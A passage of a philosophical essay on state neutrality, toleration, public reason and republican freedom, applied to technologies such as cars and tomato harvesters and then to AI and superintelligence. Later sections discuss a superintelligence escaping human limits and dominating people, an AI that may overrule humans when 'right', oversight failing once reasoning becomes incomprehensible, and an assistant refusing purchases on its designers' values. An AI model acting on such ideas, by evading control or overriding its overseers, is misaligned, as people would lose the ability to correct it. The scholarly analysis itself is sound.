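Patten defends neutrality on grounds of fairness. People have an interest in living by the values they hold, and a government that spends their taxes on somebody else's favourite sport denies them a fair opportunity to do so. Governments therefore have a weighty reason to be neutral, though other reasons can outweigh it. De Vries (2020) objects that states can't avoid giving some ways of life an advantage, and that active attempts to correct for this, including Patten's, fail to respect citizens as moral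 equals.

### When the government stays out

Imagine a government in 1900 that permits cars but builds no roads for them, and applies the same traffic laws to drivers, carters and pedestrians. It has no opinion on whether driving makes for a good life and doesn't try to encourage it. Over the next forty years, most people in a village buy cars. The village shop closes because its customers now drive to town, and the railway company shuts the branch line for lack of passengers. A villager who was happy walking to the shop and taking the train can no longer live that way, although the government's reasons and aims were neutral throughout.

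The government probably passes Patten's test too. He counts relying on the market as equal treatment, even though unusual tastes may be hard to satisfy there. But he assumes that everyone starts with a fair share of resources, so a villager too poor to buy a car might have a separate complaint.

Patten describes what happened to the villager. When a government persuades some people to give up a way of life, he says, those who keep it can be left "stuck". Their costs rise because fewer people share them, and the institutions they rely on weaken. He counts this among the burdens that make such policies unfair. A popular product can leave people stuck in the same way, but Patten would not call that unfair if the government had treated everyone equally.

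Patten considers the objection that someone who does nothing while a bully beats up a weakling has not avoided taking sides. He replies that a duty to make every way of life equally successful would be absurd, since the council would have to ensure that cricket did as well as softball. That is a good answer to a demand for equal success, but the villager might ask for much less, such as a subsidy to keep the branch line open. Patten's principle permits this subsidy if the government also does something comparable for drivers.

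Few real governments have avoided intervening like this. Governments built motorways with public money, and in the 1920s American cities began to fine pedestrians for crossing the street where they liked. Many people who would rather walk can therefore complain of unequal treatment, unlike the imagined villager.

The Canadian philosopher George Grant thought this favouritism was typical. In *Sacrificing Liberty*, Bunn (2025) describes Grant's 1965 argument that liberal societies allow all kinds of tastes in private but accept only one public goal, technological progress. Bunn finds much of this persuasive but denies that liberals have to accept it. Some liberals, such as Adam Smith, valued freedom partly as a chance to develop virtue, and a liberal of that kind could oppose a technology that got in the way. Grant also exaggerates, because liberal governments sometimes turn down technological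 progress. The US Congress, for example, stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because the public objected to the noise.

### Choices built into machines

The case for state neutrality is strongest if technologies are tools that suit any way of life. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that many are not, because the design of a machine can settle a dispute about how people live or who has power. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

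Winner's best-known example is less well supported. He reports that Robert Moses, who planned New York's parkways, had low bridges built over them to keep out the buses that poor and black New Yorkers used. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the rules already barred buses from such parkways, and that other roads led to the beach Moses was supposedly protecting.

A machine can have large effects of this kind even if nobody intends them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs to mechanisation. Shoppers got tougher, less tasty tomatoes, which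 researchers had bred to withstand machine harvesting.

Winner compares such innovations to "legislative acts or political foundings" because they set a framework that later generations have to live in. Like Collingridge, he thinks people have the most choice while a technology is new. He concludes that citizens should examine a major technology as carefully as they would a new law.

The comparison with laws fits some inventions better than others. A law binds everyone in a territory, but people can ignore most gadgets. The harvester's effects also depended on who owned it and whether anyone helped the displaced workers. Winner agrees that a similar machine could have had very different results in another setting. He makes a stronger claim only about a few technologies, such as the atom bomb, which he thinks even a democracy must keep under a rigid chain of command. His concession weakens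 the case for blaming the harvester itself, but it strengthens the case for involving the public, because there were alternatives to choose between.

The American philosopher Albert Borgmann criticised liberal neutrality more directly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he used "device" for anything that supplies a result with little skill or effort from the user. A thermostat, for example, provides heat on demand, while a fireplace needs someone to gather wood and tend it, and gives the family a place to sit together. Borgmann thought practices like tending a fire give life much of its meaning. He complained that liberals claim to leave the question of the good life open while promoting one answer, a life in which devices make everything easily available. He also held that public infrastructure can never be entirely neutral.

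Borgmann's claim that devices make life shallower is a contested view of the good. Many people who have carried coal upstairs prefer a thermostat, and a government that banned thermostats to preserve the hearth would be imposing Borgmann's values on them. But even people who love devices can accept his claim that governments spend public money on one way of life at the expense of others, because that is a complaint about fairness.

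*Borgmann and the Non-Neutrality of Technology* argues that Borgmann takes the good life into account without becoming overly paternalistic. That seems right about his proposals for sports fields and jazz festivals, which citizens with very different values could enjoy. The claim is harder to defend for his proposal that governments fund and endorse religious celebrations.

### AI as a constitution

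In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) goes further than Winner's comparison with legislation. She argues that people increasingly read, remember and decide things through AI systems, and that a few private firms write the rules for those systems. The same firm trains the model, owns the computers that run it and can change the terms of access on its own. Stanger thinks the people who depend on these systems have "no exit and no voice". If they switch to a rival firm, they can't take with them the months of conversations that made the old system useful.

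Stanger wants users to be able to move that history between providers, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. She also proposes identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities, stronger privacy, and a federation of small systems under local bodies such as public libraries. She thinks running a model on one's own laptop would not be enough if the vendor still wrote the permissions and could revise them.

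Calling this a constitution is apt in one respect, because a constitution settles who may make and change the rules, and AI companies settle that for their own services. But a constitution also binds people who never agreed to it, whereas a private customer who dislikes one company's terms can usually try another company, or do many tasks without AI. "No exit" therefore overstates that customer's position. It is more accurate for people whose employer, school or welfare office has chosen a system for them. Letting people move their data would make it easier to change provider, but it would not help someone who wants to live without AI, or who is in danger from a system that somebody else runs.

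### Why exit matters to toleration

People find it easier to tolerate a practice when those who suffer from it can leave. Someone may think a strict monastery ruins its monks' lives and still tolerate it, because any monk who comes to agree can leave.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He therefore proposed a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like and anyone may leave, but nobody may impose their own utopia on others. A community could ban private property among its members because they chose to live there and could go elsewhere, though Nozick thought no national government may do so.

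Nozick developed this framework from a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, and everyone in it can leave for a world of their own. Your world will last only if its inhabitants can't imagine another that they would prefer and whose inhabitants would accept them. One world can affect another only by drawing away its inhabitants. Nozick noted that real communities also affect one another in other ways and need some means of settling their disputes. A project that affects everyone does not fit his framework, because people who dislike it can't escape its effects by founding a community without it.

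In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He would tolerate even communities that treat their members harshly, as long as the members are free to leave, and he denies that having a lot to lose by leaving makes anyone less free to leave. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that girls often have the least chance to use this freedom, because a community may give them little schooling and marry them off early.

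Okin's objection also applies to technologies. If people can refuse to own a car only by giving up their jobs, their legal freedom to refuse does little to justify the arrangement to them. Kukathas himself held that freedom to leave a group depends on a wider society being open to those who leave. People who want to escape a practice that has spread everywhere have no such society to go to.

### Losing exit without coercion

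People can lose the option of living without a technology even though nobody forces them to adopt it. Suppose that life without the technology is better when others live that way too, because they keep its shops and customs going. The value of living without it is 10 times the share of people who also do so. Adopting it is worth 12 to enthusiasts, who make up 45% of the population, and 6 to everyone else.

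At first nobody has the technology, so everyone's life is worth 10. The enthusiasts adopt it because life with it is worth 12 to them. Now only 55% of people live without it, so life without it is worth only 5.5. The rest then adopt it too, because life with it is worth 6 to them.

| | Before | Once the enthusiasts adopt | Once everyone adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts (45%) | 10 | 12 | 12 |
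| Everyone else (55%) | 10 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

Most people end up with 6 where they once had 10, though nobody threatened or deceived them and each made the best choice available. Even if the majority had agreed to hold out, they would have had only 5.5 each. Anyone who tried to go back alone at the end would have almost nothing.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If only 30% of people were enthusiasts, life without the technology would still be worth 7 to the rest, so they would not adopt it, but they would be 3 worse off than before. They would adopt it once enthusiasts made up more than 40%. If adopting were worth 20 to the original 45%, the average would rise to 12.3, and the enthusiasts could in principle compensate everyone else and still be better off.

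Something similar seems to happen with social media. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported experiments with American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted about $59 to give it up for four weeks while other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. If students stay on TikTok in these circumstances, that doesn't show that it makes their lives better.

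Nozick would deny that the losers in the numerical example have a complaint. He held that a choice is still voluntary when other people have narrowed it by acting within their rights. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all rank the other sex in the same order, so that the most popular man and woman marry, then the next most popular, and so on. The last pair can only marry each other or stay single, but nobody has forced them to do either. Nozick is right about marriage, and by the same reasoning the enthusiasts did not coerce anybody. That rules out government action only if governments must limit themselves to acting against wrongs such as force, theft and fraud, as Nozick believed.

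A government could act here without judging which life is better, because its reason would be that most people are losing something they themselves value. That satisfies neutrality of justification. A complete ban would be hard on the enthusiasts, so it might be fairer to keep some places free of the technology. *Implications of Liberal Neutrality for Environmental Policy* (1998) argues similarly that neutrality supports accommodating competing activities in natural resource policy, since governments can favour some ways of life by deciding who uses land and water. American wilderness areas are a rough example, since the law generally keeps motor vehicles out of them but allows driving almost everywhere else.

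### Whether this condemns all innovation

Printing, cars and contraception all changed the options of people who had never asked for them. If that were enough to rule out a project, it would rule out almost every major invention. Many people start instead from the presumption of liberty, which *Ethical principles for assessing new technologies* (2019) applies to technology as a "liberty of innovation and creation". When lawyers for farmworkers sued the University of California over research on machines such as the tomato harvester, the university similarly argued that accepting their claims would force it to give up all research that might have a practical use. An appeal court ruled for the university in 1989.

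Critics can reply that projects differ in how much they change. The more useful measure is how good a life remains for people who do without the technology. Total effect doesn't help the critics, because printing changed Europe as profoundly as almost any machine has. But for generations after Gutenberg, most Europeans could not read, so a person who never opened a book could live much as before. By contrast, a person without a car is much worse off in a village that has lost its shop and its trains.

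The speed of the change also matters, because workers need a skill to last their whole working lives. If a trade declines over sixty years, older workers can finish their careers while younger ones learn something else. Most of Britain's handloom weavers lost their livelihoods in about thirty years.

A third difference is whether people can go back. About 400,000 Amish people in North America live mostly without cars of their own, and their congregations decide which technologies to accept. They can keep this up because they live near one another, so most of the people they deal with also travel by horse and buggy. In the numerical example, if the 55% could form separate towns without the technology, their lives would be worth 10 again. This is how Nozick hoped his framework would work. Separation works fairly well for cars, although the Amish still share the roads with them. It would not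 have worked for leaded petrol, because the Amish breathed the same air as everyone else, and it would not work for a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Contraception is a harder case. The economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz argued in 1996 that wider access to contraception and abortion had made life worse for some American women who wanted neither. Many men had once felt obliged to marry a girlfriend who became pregnant, but that expectation faded once other women could avoid or end a pregnancy. If the economists are right, these women lost an option in much the same way as the majority in the example, and the change was quick and hard to reverse.

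Few liberals think this justified banning the pill, because a ban would have denied women who wanted the pill control over their own bodies and family lives. Patten gives extra weight to choices about sexuality and family for similar reasons. A company's wish to build something does not carry the same weight, though the needs of the people who would use it might. The loss of an option therefore matters, but it should be weighed against what others would lose if the project stopped. Critics can insist on counting this loss without condemning every invention that removes an option.

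### Giving up neutrality

Joseph Raz thought liberals should reject neutrality altogether. He was a perfectionist, someone who bases ethics or politics on an objective account of the good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2007). In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments may help people live well, and that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good.

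Raz argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and he imagines two people who are not autonomous because they lack such a range. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to live on but can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A woman shares an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive.

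Raz adds that many good options exist only because a society supports them. A couple can't practise monogamous marriage by themselves, for example, because it depends on a culture that recognises it. Similarly, the villager who liked to walk to the shop and take the train can't keep the branch line open just by using it, so a government that thinks this way of life is worth preserving may have good reason to support it.

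Patten objects that perfectionist policies are unfair to people whose values they fail to change, who help pay for them but get nothing in return. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that moderate policies need not be unfair to any particular group and involve only indirect, justifiable coercion. Patten himself accepts that a small subsidy might be worth some unfairness if it kept a valuable option such as opera from vanishing. The same reasoning could sometimes justify a small subsidy for a valuable way of life that a new technology is about to end.

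But Raz's principle does not protect any particular way of life. He later wrote that almost every society probably has an adequate range of options, even if many societies shut some groups out of them. The villager may not want any of the thousands of ways to live that a modern city offers.

Perfectionism can also favour the builders of a technology. If a government may promote good lives, it may promote a technology it expects to improve them, even over the objections of people who would rather do without it. Builders who now ask the state to stay out could ask for its help instead, and their critics would have to argue about whether the life the technology would bring is a good one.

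## Whether private builders owe everyone a justification

Citizens will probably never agree on whether the life a new technology would bring is a good one. Governments have to make laws despite such disagreements, and many liberal philosophers think governments may make only laws they can justify to people with very different values. A private project can change people's lives as much as a law can, so its critics may reasonably ask whether the builder owes everyone a justification too.

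### Rawls's principle and its limits

The best-known version of this requirement is Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which the essay *reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes. Under this principle, citizens exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials they can reasonably expect one another to endorse as free and equal people. Rawls set this high standard partly because political power is always backed by government sanctions and is therefore coercive. People who think freely and carefully also end up with different religions and moral philosophies, so a government can't justify coercing all of them by appealing to just one of those views.

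Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, gives the example of Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Geneva burned as a heretic in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him, but he could not reasonably have accepted Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen. Calvin's reasons therefore fail Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms for living together to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms without pressure or manipulation.

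Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials, meaning the structure of government and citizens' basic rights, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. Even on these subjects, it applies mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office. Ordinary citizens should hold officials to it and think like legislators when they vote, but Rawls considered this a moral duty that the law must not enforce. Public reason does not apply to what he called the background culture, which includes churches, universities and other associations.

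Rawls limited his principles of justice in a similar way. One of them requires economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off, but a surgeon may take a better-paid job without checking whether the move helps the poor. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes a conventional view that these principles do not govern private law, such as contract law, either.

### The builder's defence

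This limit is a builder's best defence. A company that develops a new technology commands nobody, and it has no police or prisons to punish people who ignore its wishes. Its founders may want to glorify God or to get rich. Rawls would not require them to defend those aims to the whole country, just as he would not require a monastery to explain itself to atheists.

The limit also serves citizens, who set aside their full view of the truth when they make basic laws and in return can live by it everywhere else. If inventors needed reasons that everyone could accept, people with unusual ideas could pursue only the projects that conventional people already liked. Critics who think a technology is dangerous can campaign for a law against it. If the law passes, the builder must obey it, but the officials who make it are using force and so owe the builder a justification.

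Some philosophers think Rawls drew the limit too narrowly. Almost any law affects somebody's rights or income, so it is hard to separate basic justice from ordinary legislation. Quong (2004), in *The Scope of Public Reason*, doubts that there are good grounds for the narrow view and contrasts it with a broad view, on which public reason should govern, whenever possible, all political decisions in which citizens coerce one another. A builder can accept the broad view too, because designing a machine is not a political decision.

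The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason describes two views that extend the requirement of justification beyond the state. One applies it to coercion by private individuals and groups, but a builder who threatens nobody can deny coercing anyone. The philosopher Gerald Gaus goes further and applies it to social morality, which covers every occasion when people tell one another how they ought to behave.

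Gaus's view also applies to the toleration argument. A builder who works quietly makes no demands on anyone, but telling critics that they must leave the project alone is a moral demand, and Gaus's view requires it to be supported by reasons the critics themselves have. Nearly everyone wants to be left alone in their own affairs, so such reasons are easy to find when the project is the builder's own affair. They are harder to find when the critics' children will have to live with the results.

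### Effects that begin at birth

Critics can use Rawls's reason for focusing on basic institutions to argue for looking beyond them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called these institutions the basic structure of society. They include the constitution, markets, property and the family, and they distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. He made them the primary subject of justice because their effects are profound and begin at birth. A child born into a poor family has different prospects from a child born into a rich one, and neither has done anything to deserve them.

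Some private projects shape people's lives from the start. A child who grows up in a town designed around the car can reach very little without one, and a baby born beside a busy road in 1970 breathed lead from its first day. Rawls says that we enter the basic structure "only by birth and exit only by death". A club need not justify its rules to everyone, partly because members who dislike them can resign, but people have no such option with a project that affects everyone.

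The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related objection to Rawls in the 1990s. Customs within families, such as expecting daughters to do more housework than sons, can shape people's prospects as deeply as laws do, although the police don't enforce them. Cohen argued that Rawls therefore can't confine justice to coercive institutions if what matters is how profoundly people are affected. If coercion matters instead, Rawls needs a different reason for concentrating on the basic structure.

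Cohen's argument weakens the builder's claim that only coercive power needs justifying, but effects alone can't create a duty of public justification. A preacher who converts most of a country will profoundly affect every child born there afterwards. Rawls and most liberals would still let the preacher speak from faith. The preacher's followers, at least, can think about what they hear and reject it.

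A project comes closer to being part of the basic structure when it settles the terms on which people get work, credit or a hearing. Leaded petrol set no such terms. Its victims had a strong complaint, but the harm principle already covers it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* gives examples of AI systems that already set some of these terms by ranking speech, filtering job applicants and sorting claims. The paper uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean people's belief that those with power hold it rightfully. A company could win that belief through good service and still fail Rawls's test, or pass the test and remain unpopular.

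Even if a project belonged to the basic structure, its builder would not have to reason like a judge. Property law is part of the basic structure, yet a shopkeeper may open a shop for any reason. Legislators, not shopkeepers, owe a justification for the laws on what shopkeepers may own and do. Similarly, a founder may build an AI system out of religious zeal, but legislators need better reasons for a law that lets one company's system decide who gets a mortgage.

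Builders can also take on the duty themselves by taking part in politics. A company that asks a legislature for special legal protection is proposing a law. If the proposal concerns basic rights, then on Rawls's view the company's executives, like other citizens, should be able to support it with public reasons. Rawls also worried that corporations distort public deliberation by paying for election campaigns. A builder that funds campaigns can't consistently avoid the duty by appealing to a limit meant for private life.

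This way around the limit is incomplete when a project affects other countries. Rawls's principle covers only how citizens of one society justify their laws to each other. American legislators could allow a project that endangered the whole world and justify it to every American without giving any reason to a farmer in Kenya.

### Power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom offers a more direct argument, because it applies to private power as well as the government's. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and equates freedom with having no master. As Sparrow (2023) explains in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Pettit thinks one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect other people's interests as those people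 understand them.

In Pettit's example, a horse goes where it likes, but only because its rider lets the reins hang loose. A slave with a kind master is in the same position. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still has to worry about the master's moods.

Power can also interfere without dominating. A tax collector takes people's money whether they like it or not, but in a well-run democracy people can challenge the bill in court, argue against the tax and vote out the government. Pettit asks whether people can more or less effectively contest decisions that ignore their interests. He also proposes an everyday check called the eyeball test, which holds that free people can look one another in the eye without needing to flatter or cringe.

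On this theory, a company that could take an irreversible step affecting everyone, with nobody able to stop it, would dominate everyone before it did anything, even if its intentions were good. If a government could actually stop the company, the company would no longer have this unchecked power, even if the government chose not to intervene. The public's power to stop a project is therefore part of what makes leaving it alone compatible with freedom. A builder who asks for toleration while trying to put the project beyond anyone's control undermines the best reason for tolerating it.

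### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers who worry about such a future try to make sure the machines will care about us. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeed, we will be enslaved, because the machines will still have the power over us that a kind owner has over a pet.

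Sparrow considers several replies. A friendly system might interfere only in our interests, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask what we want and do it, as a civil service does for elected politicians. This would help only if we could restrain the system when it failed to persuade us. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, whereas people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it.

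The designers of a superintelligence might guarantee that it never wants to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks the machine would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if it could not act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its aims permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours.

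He concludes that concern for human freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. The conclusion is conditional, because he has no settled opinion on how likely superintelligence is. He also allows that people might sometimes be right to accept the status of pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

Sparrow concentrates on a machine with aims of its own, but a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would raise the same problem. The company that owned it would have the power he fears, and everyone else would depend on the company's goodwill. Making the machine obedient would protect the public only if somebody could also control the company.

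### Whether constrained power still dominates

One reply to Sparrow is that great power need not be arbitrary. A water company could ruin a household by turning off the supply, but most customers don't fear that it will. The law limits when it may disconnect them, a regulator can punish it, and customers can complain to a court. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a definition that fits this case, on which power over people is arbitrary if it is "not reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, etc." that give them control over how others use it.

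A superintelligence under similar control would not dominate anyone, and Sparrow could agree. It would still be an open question whether such control is possible. The definition requires rules that give people control, so a built-in restriction that nobody could revise might not be enough. For example, a machine that could never stop feeding us, even if we asked it to, would be constrained but not accountable to us.

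Luck also questions Sparrow's suggestion that a machine with hardwired limits on its desires might not count as an agent. Most people could not form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to want certain things and still be intelligent. This point about agency is convincing, but engineers would still need to work out how to build such limits.

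In the main argument, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but questions whether that would be so bad. Many philosophers conceive of a God who could also interfere with us at will and whom nobody could remove from power. If Sparrow's argument is sound, people should hope that this God doesn't exist. Luck thinks many believers and unbelievers will reject that conclusion and should therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

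Luck rejects the premise that we should want as much freedom as possible. Imagine that people grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. A superintelligence that can never act against our interests lets them, while one that can sometimes overrule us stops them. Luck prefers the future with the second machine, and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which allows interference when it is right. Parents similarly have power over their children that the children can't control, and taking all of it away would leave the children worse off.

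The alien example is persuasive because Luck tells us that the machine is right. In practice, people would have to decide whether to trust it without knowing that, and Pettit worries that they would have no remedy if they were wrong. Children also grow up and leave their parents' control. Luck recognises that adults differ from children, and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

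The dispute matters because people often defend superintelligence by pointing to its best possible outcome. Luck compares the choice to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would refuse to board whatever the odds. Sparrow thinks friendly superintelligence resembles the hijacking, whereas Luck thinks it might resemble the safe arrival.

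### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Suppose a legislature accepts that it owes the public a justification for a project of this kind. It still has to know what would count as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle as a condition on a coercive law *L* and a public *P*:

*L* is justified in *P* if and only if each member *i* of *P* has sufficient reason *R<sub>i</sub>* to endorse *L*.

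Consensus accounts require reasons that everyone can share. Jonathan Quong defends a version in which people need not all rely on the same reason. Albert can support a law because it promotes equal opportunity and Betty because it protects religious freedom, provided that everyone recognises both considerations as valid. But Albert cannot rely on a claim that only members of his church accept.

Convergence accounts, which Gaus defended, allow each person to have a completely different reason for accepting a law. Someone with apples and someone with bananas can both gain from a swap without caring why the other wants it. In the same way, Albert and Betty might each have a religious reason, baffling to the other, to accept the same law. Gaus considered what people would be justified in believing after a respectable amount of good reasoning from their own starting points, rather than simply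 counting their current opinions.

Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, also defends convergence, but *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* notes that it remains a minority position. Its supporters say that a law must be justified to each person, so it makes no sense to ignore the reasons that person cares about most. Quong objects that one citizen can regard another's reason as a real justification for her only if he accepts the controversial theory that justification varies from person to person. Other critics add that people who never share reasons can't be sure their fellow citizens are committed to justifying laws to one another.

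Convergence also makes it easy for a law to fail, because a single person without a sufficient reason defeats it. If each resident of a town of 10,000 independently has a 99.9% chance of having a sufficient reason, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 22,000. People's reasons are not independent, and Gaus's idealisation removes some objections, but the difficulty is serious. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham argues that one way of handling disagreement about public justification itself would leave few laws, if any, publicly justified.

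### Transcending biology and curing disease

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about a project, depending on how its supporters defend it. Suppose a proposed law would license a company to build superintelligence, pay part of the cost from taxes and remove protesters from the site. The law would coerce taxpayers and protesters, so it needs a public justification even if the company's private plans do not.

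Some supporters say that the project would let humans transcend biology, a phrase from the subtitle of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. On a consensus account, this can't justify the law, because it depends on the view that leaving the human body behind would be an improvement, which many reasonable people deny. The vision is secular, but that doesn't help, because Rawls treats secular philosophical doctrines the same way as religious ones and counts neither as a source of public reasons. Opponents likewise can't justify a ban by saying that transcending biology would insult God or betray human nature.

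On a convergence account, their vision could give Kurzweil's admirers a sufficient reason, but a Christian who looks forward to the resurrection of the body needs a different one, and so does someone who likes being an ordinary human. The law could pass without anyone agreeing about the future of the species if the project offered each of them something they valued. If all it offered them was a future they dreaded, the law would fail, however rational Kurzweil's admirers were.

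Curing disease is a much better public reason. People need health for almost any life they might choose, and Rawls lists the general welfare among the values to which citizens may appeal. Even someone who refuses medicine on religious grounds can understand why the state helps other people get it. On a consensus account, the aim is therefore acceptable, but the law also has to be a good way of achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public justification gives the example of an anti-poverty programme justified by a shared concern for the poor. If another programme would reduce poverty more effectively, that can undercut the justification for the first.

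Likewise, if researchers could find most of the cures with specialised tools that endangered nobody, a shared interest in health would support those tools instead. Rawls lets citizens argue from their wider beliefs as long as they later supply sufficient public reasons. A founder who dreams of transcending biology may therefore defend the project in medical terms, but the medical case has to justify the whole project, including its risks, not just the part that makes medicines.

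Evidence is another difficulty. Rawls wanted people to rely on widely accepted facts and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. The claims that superintelligence would cure most diseases and that it would kill everyone are both disputed forecasts. A strict consensus account might exclude both and leave legislators with little basis for a decision. It seems more sensible to let legislators use disputed forecasts if they are honest about the uncertainty and open to challenge, since ignoring a possible catastrophe is hardly neutral.

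Convergence also makes the medical defence harder to sustain. A patient with an incurable illness may have sufficient reason to accept a serious risk for the chance of a cure, while a healthy parent of young children may not, even though both want diseases cured. On Gaus's account, their shared aim won't justify the law to the parent if the danger gives the parent a good enough reason to reject the law.

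### Reasons that people could not follow

All these accounts assume that citizens can understand and assess the reasons they are given. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and have seldom needed to say so. Rost tests the assumption on an imaginary superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Humans keep formal power to overrule or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost even assumes that the system is trying to do its job.

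Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, although its developer kept secret how it worked. The program was opaque, but an expert with access could have explained it. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but may be unable to follow a superintelligence whose usefulness depends on thinking in ways humans can't.

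If so, the system could not offer citizens the kind of justification Rawls requires, because they could not tell whether its reasons were acceptable. Pettit requires that citizens be able to contest decisions, and they would struggle to do so because they could not tell which of the system's decisions went against their interests. Rost thinks both problems call for new political theory. Better institutional design might solve other problems, such as depending on a single system.

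Most voters could not set interest rates, but legislators can still hold a central bank to account. They can read its minutes, question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. If the minutes are unhelpful, the other checks still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence these checks would tend to fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge performance for themselves.

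One possible answer is to judge the system by its results. People rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, because they can see whether patients recover. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy and draws on Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also influence the measures people use to judge it.

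Rost's conclusion could seem inevitable, since democratic theories are bound to reject a ruler whom citizens can't understand. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and secret sentencing software doing badly. That is a fair answer, but the tests may still be wrong for such a different case. A more permissive theory would have to base legitimacy on something like results, and replace public contestation with constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference. Having several systems check one another might help.

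The argument also assumes that people could not understand the system's reasoning, which may prove false. If researchers learned to translate that reasoning into terms people could follow, legitimacy would become an engineering problem. And Rost is discussing a system with authority to govern. A laboratory that used a superintelligence to suggest drugs could test them in ordinary trials, and patients could refuse them. Rost's objection would apply to that system only if people began to let it decide matters they could no longer check.

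### Political justification and moral uncertainty

Someone also has to decide which values an AI system should follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving this to moral experts with letting the people affected decide. They start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and about whether moral questions have objective answers. If designers knew the correct values, they could justify a system by showing that it followed them. Since they don't, the justification has a gap, which supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill by giving everyone a say.

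Steingrüber and Baum treat political justification as a substitute for a moral proof that nobody has, so a convincing proof would make it unnecessary. Rawls, by contrast, thought that even a true doctrine could not justify coercing people who reasonably rejected it. The difference would matter if a company announced that its AI had worked out the correct morality. On Steingrüber and Baum's view, people would need to check the proof, but on Rawls's view the company would still owe them reasons they could accept.

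Steingrüber and Baum say that supporters of democracy must establish four things to show that it is needed to prevent wrongful coercion: a system's values can coerce its users, this coercion needs justification, a democratic process can provide that justification, and experts have no other way to solve the problem.

None of these is easy to establish. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of eating it. If users can easily shop for themselves or switch to another assistant, the refusal doesn't coerce them, any more than a vegan supermarket does. But if everyone had to use that assistant to buy food, the designers would be coercing people through it.

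Democratic procedures also need justification. Before people can vote on an AI's values, somebody has to decide who votes and how, and reasonable people may disagree about that too. Even a fair process might produce agreement only on a few vague principles. Designers would then have to fill in the details, and the original objection would apply to their choices.

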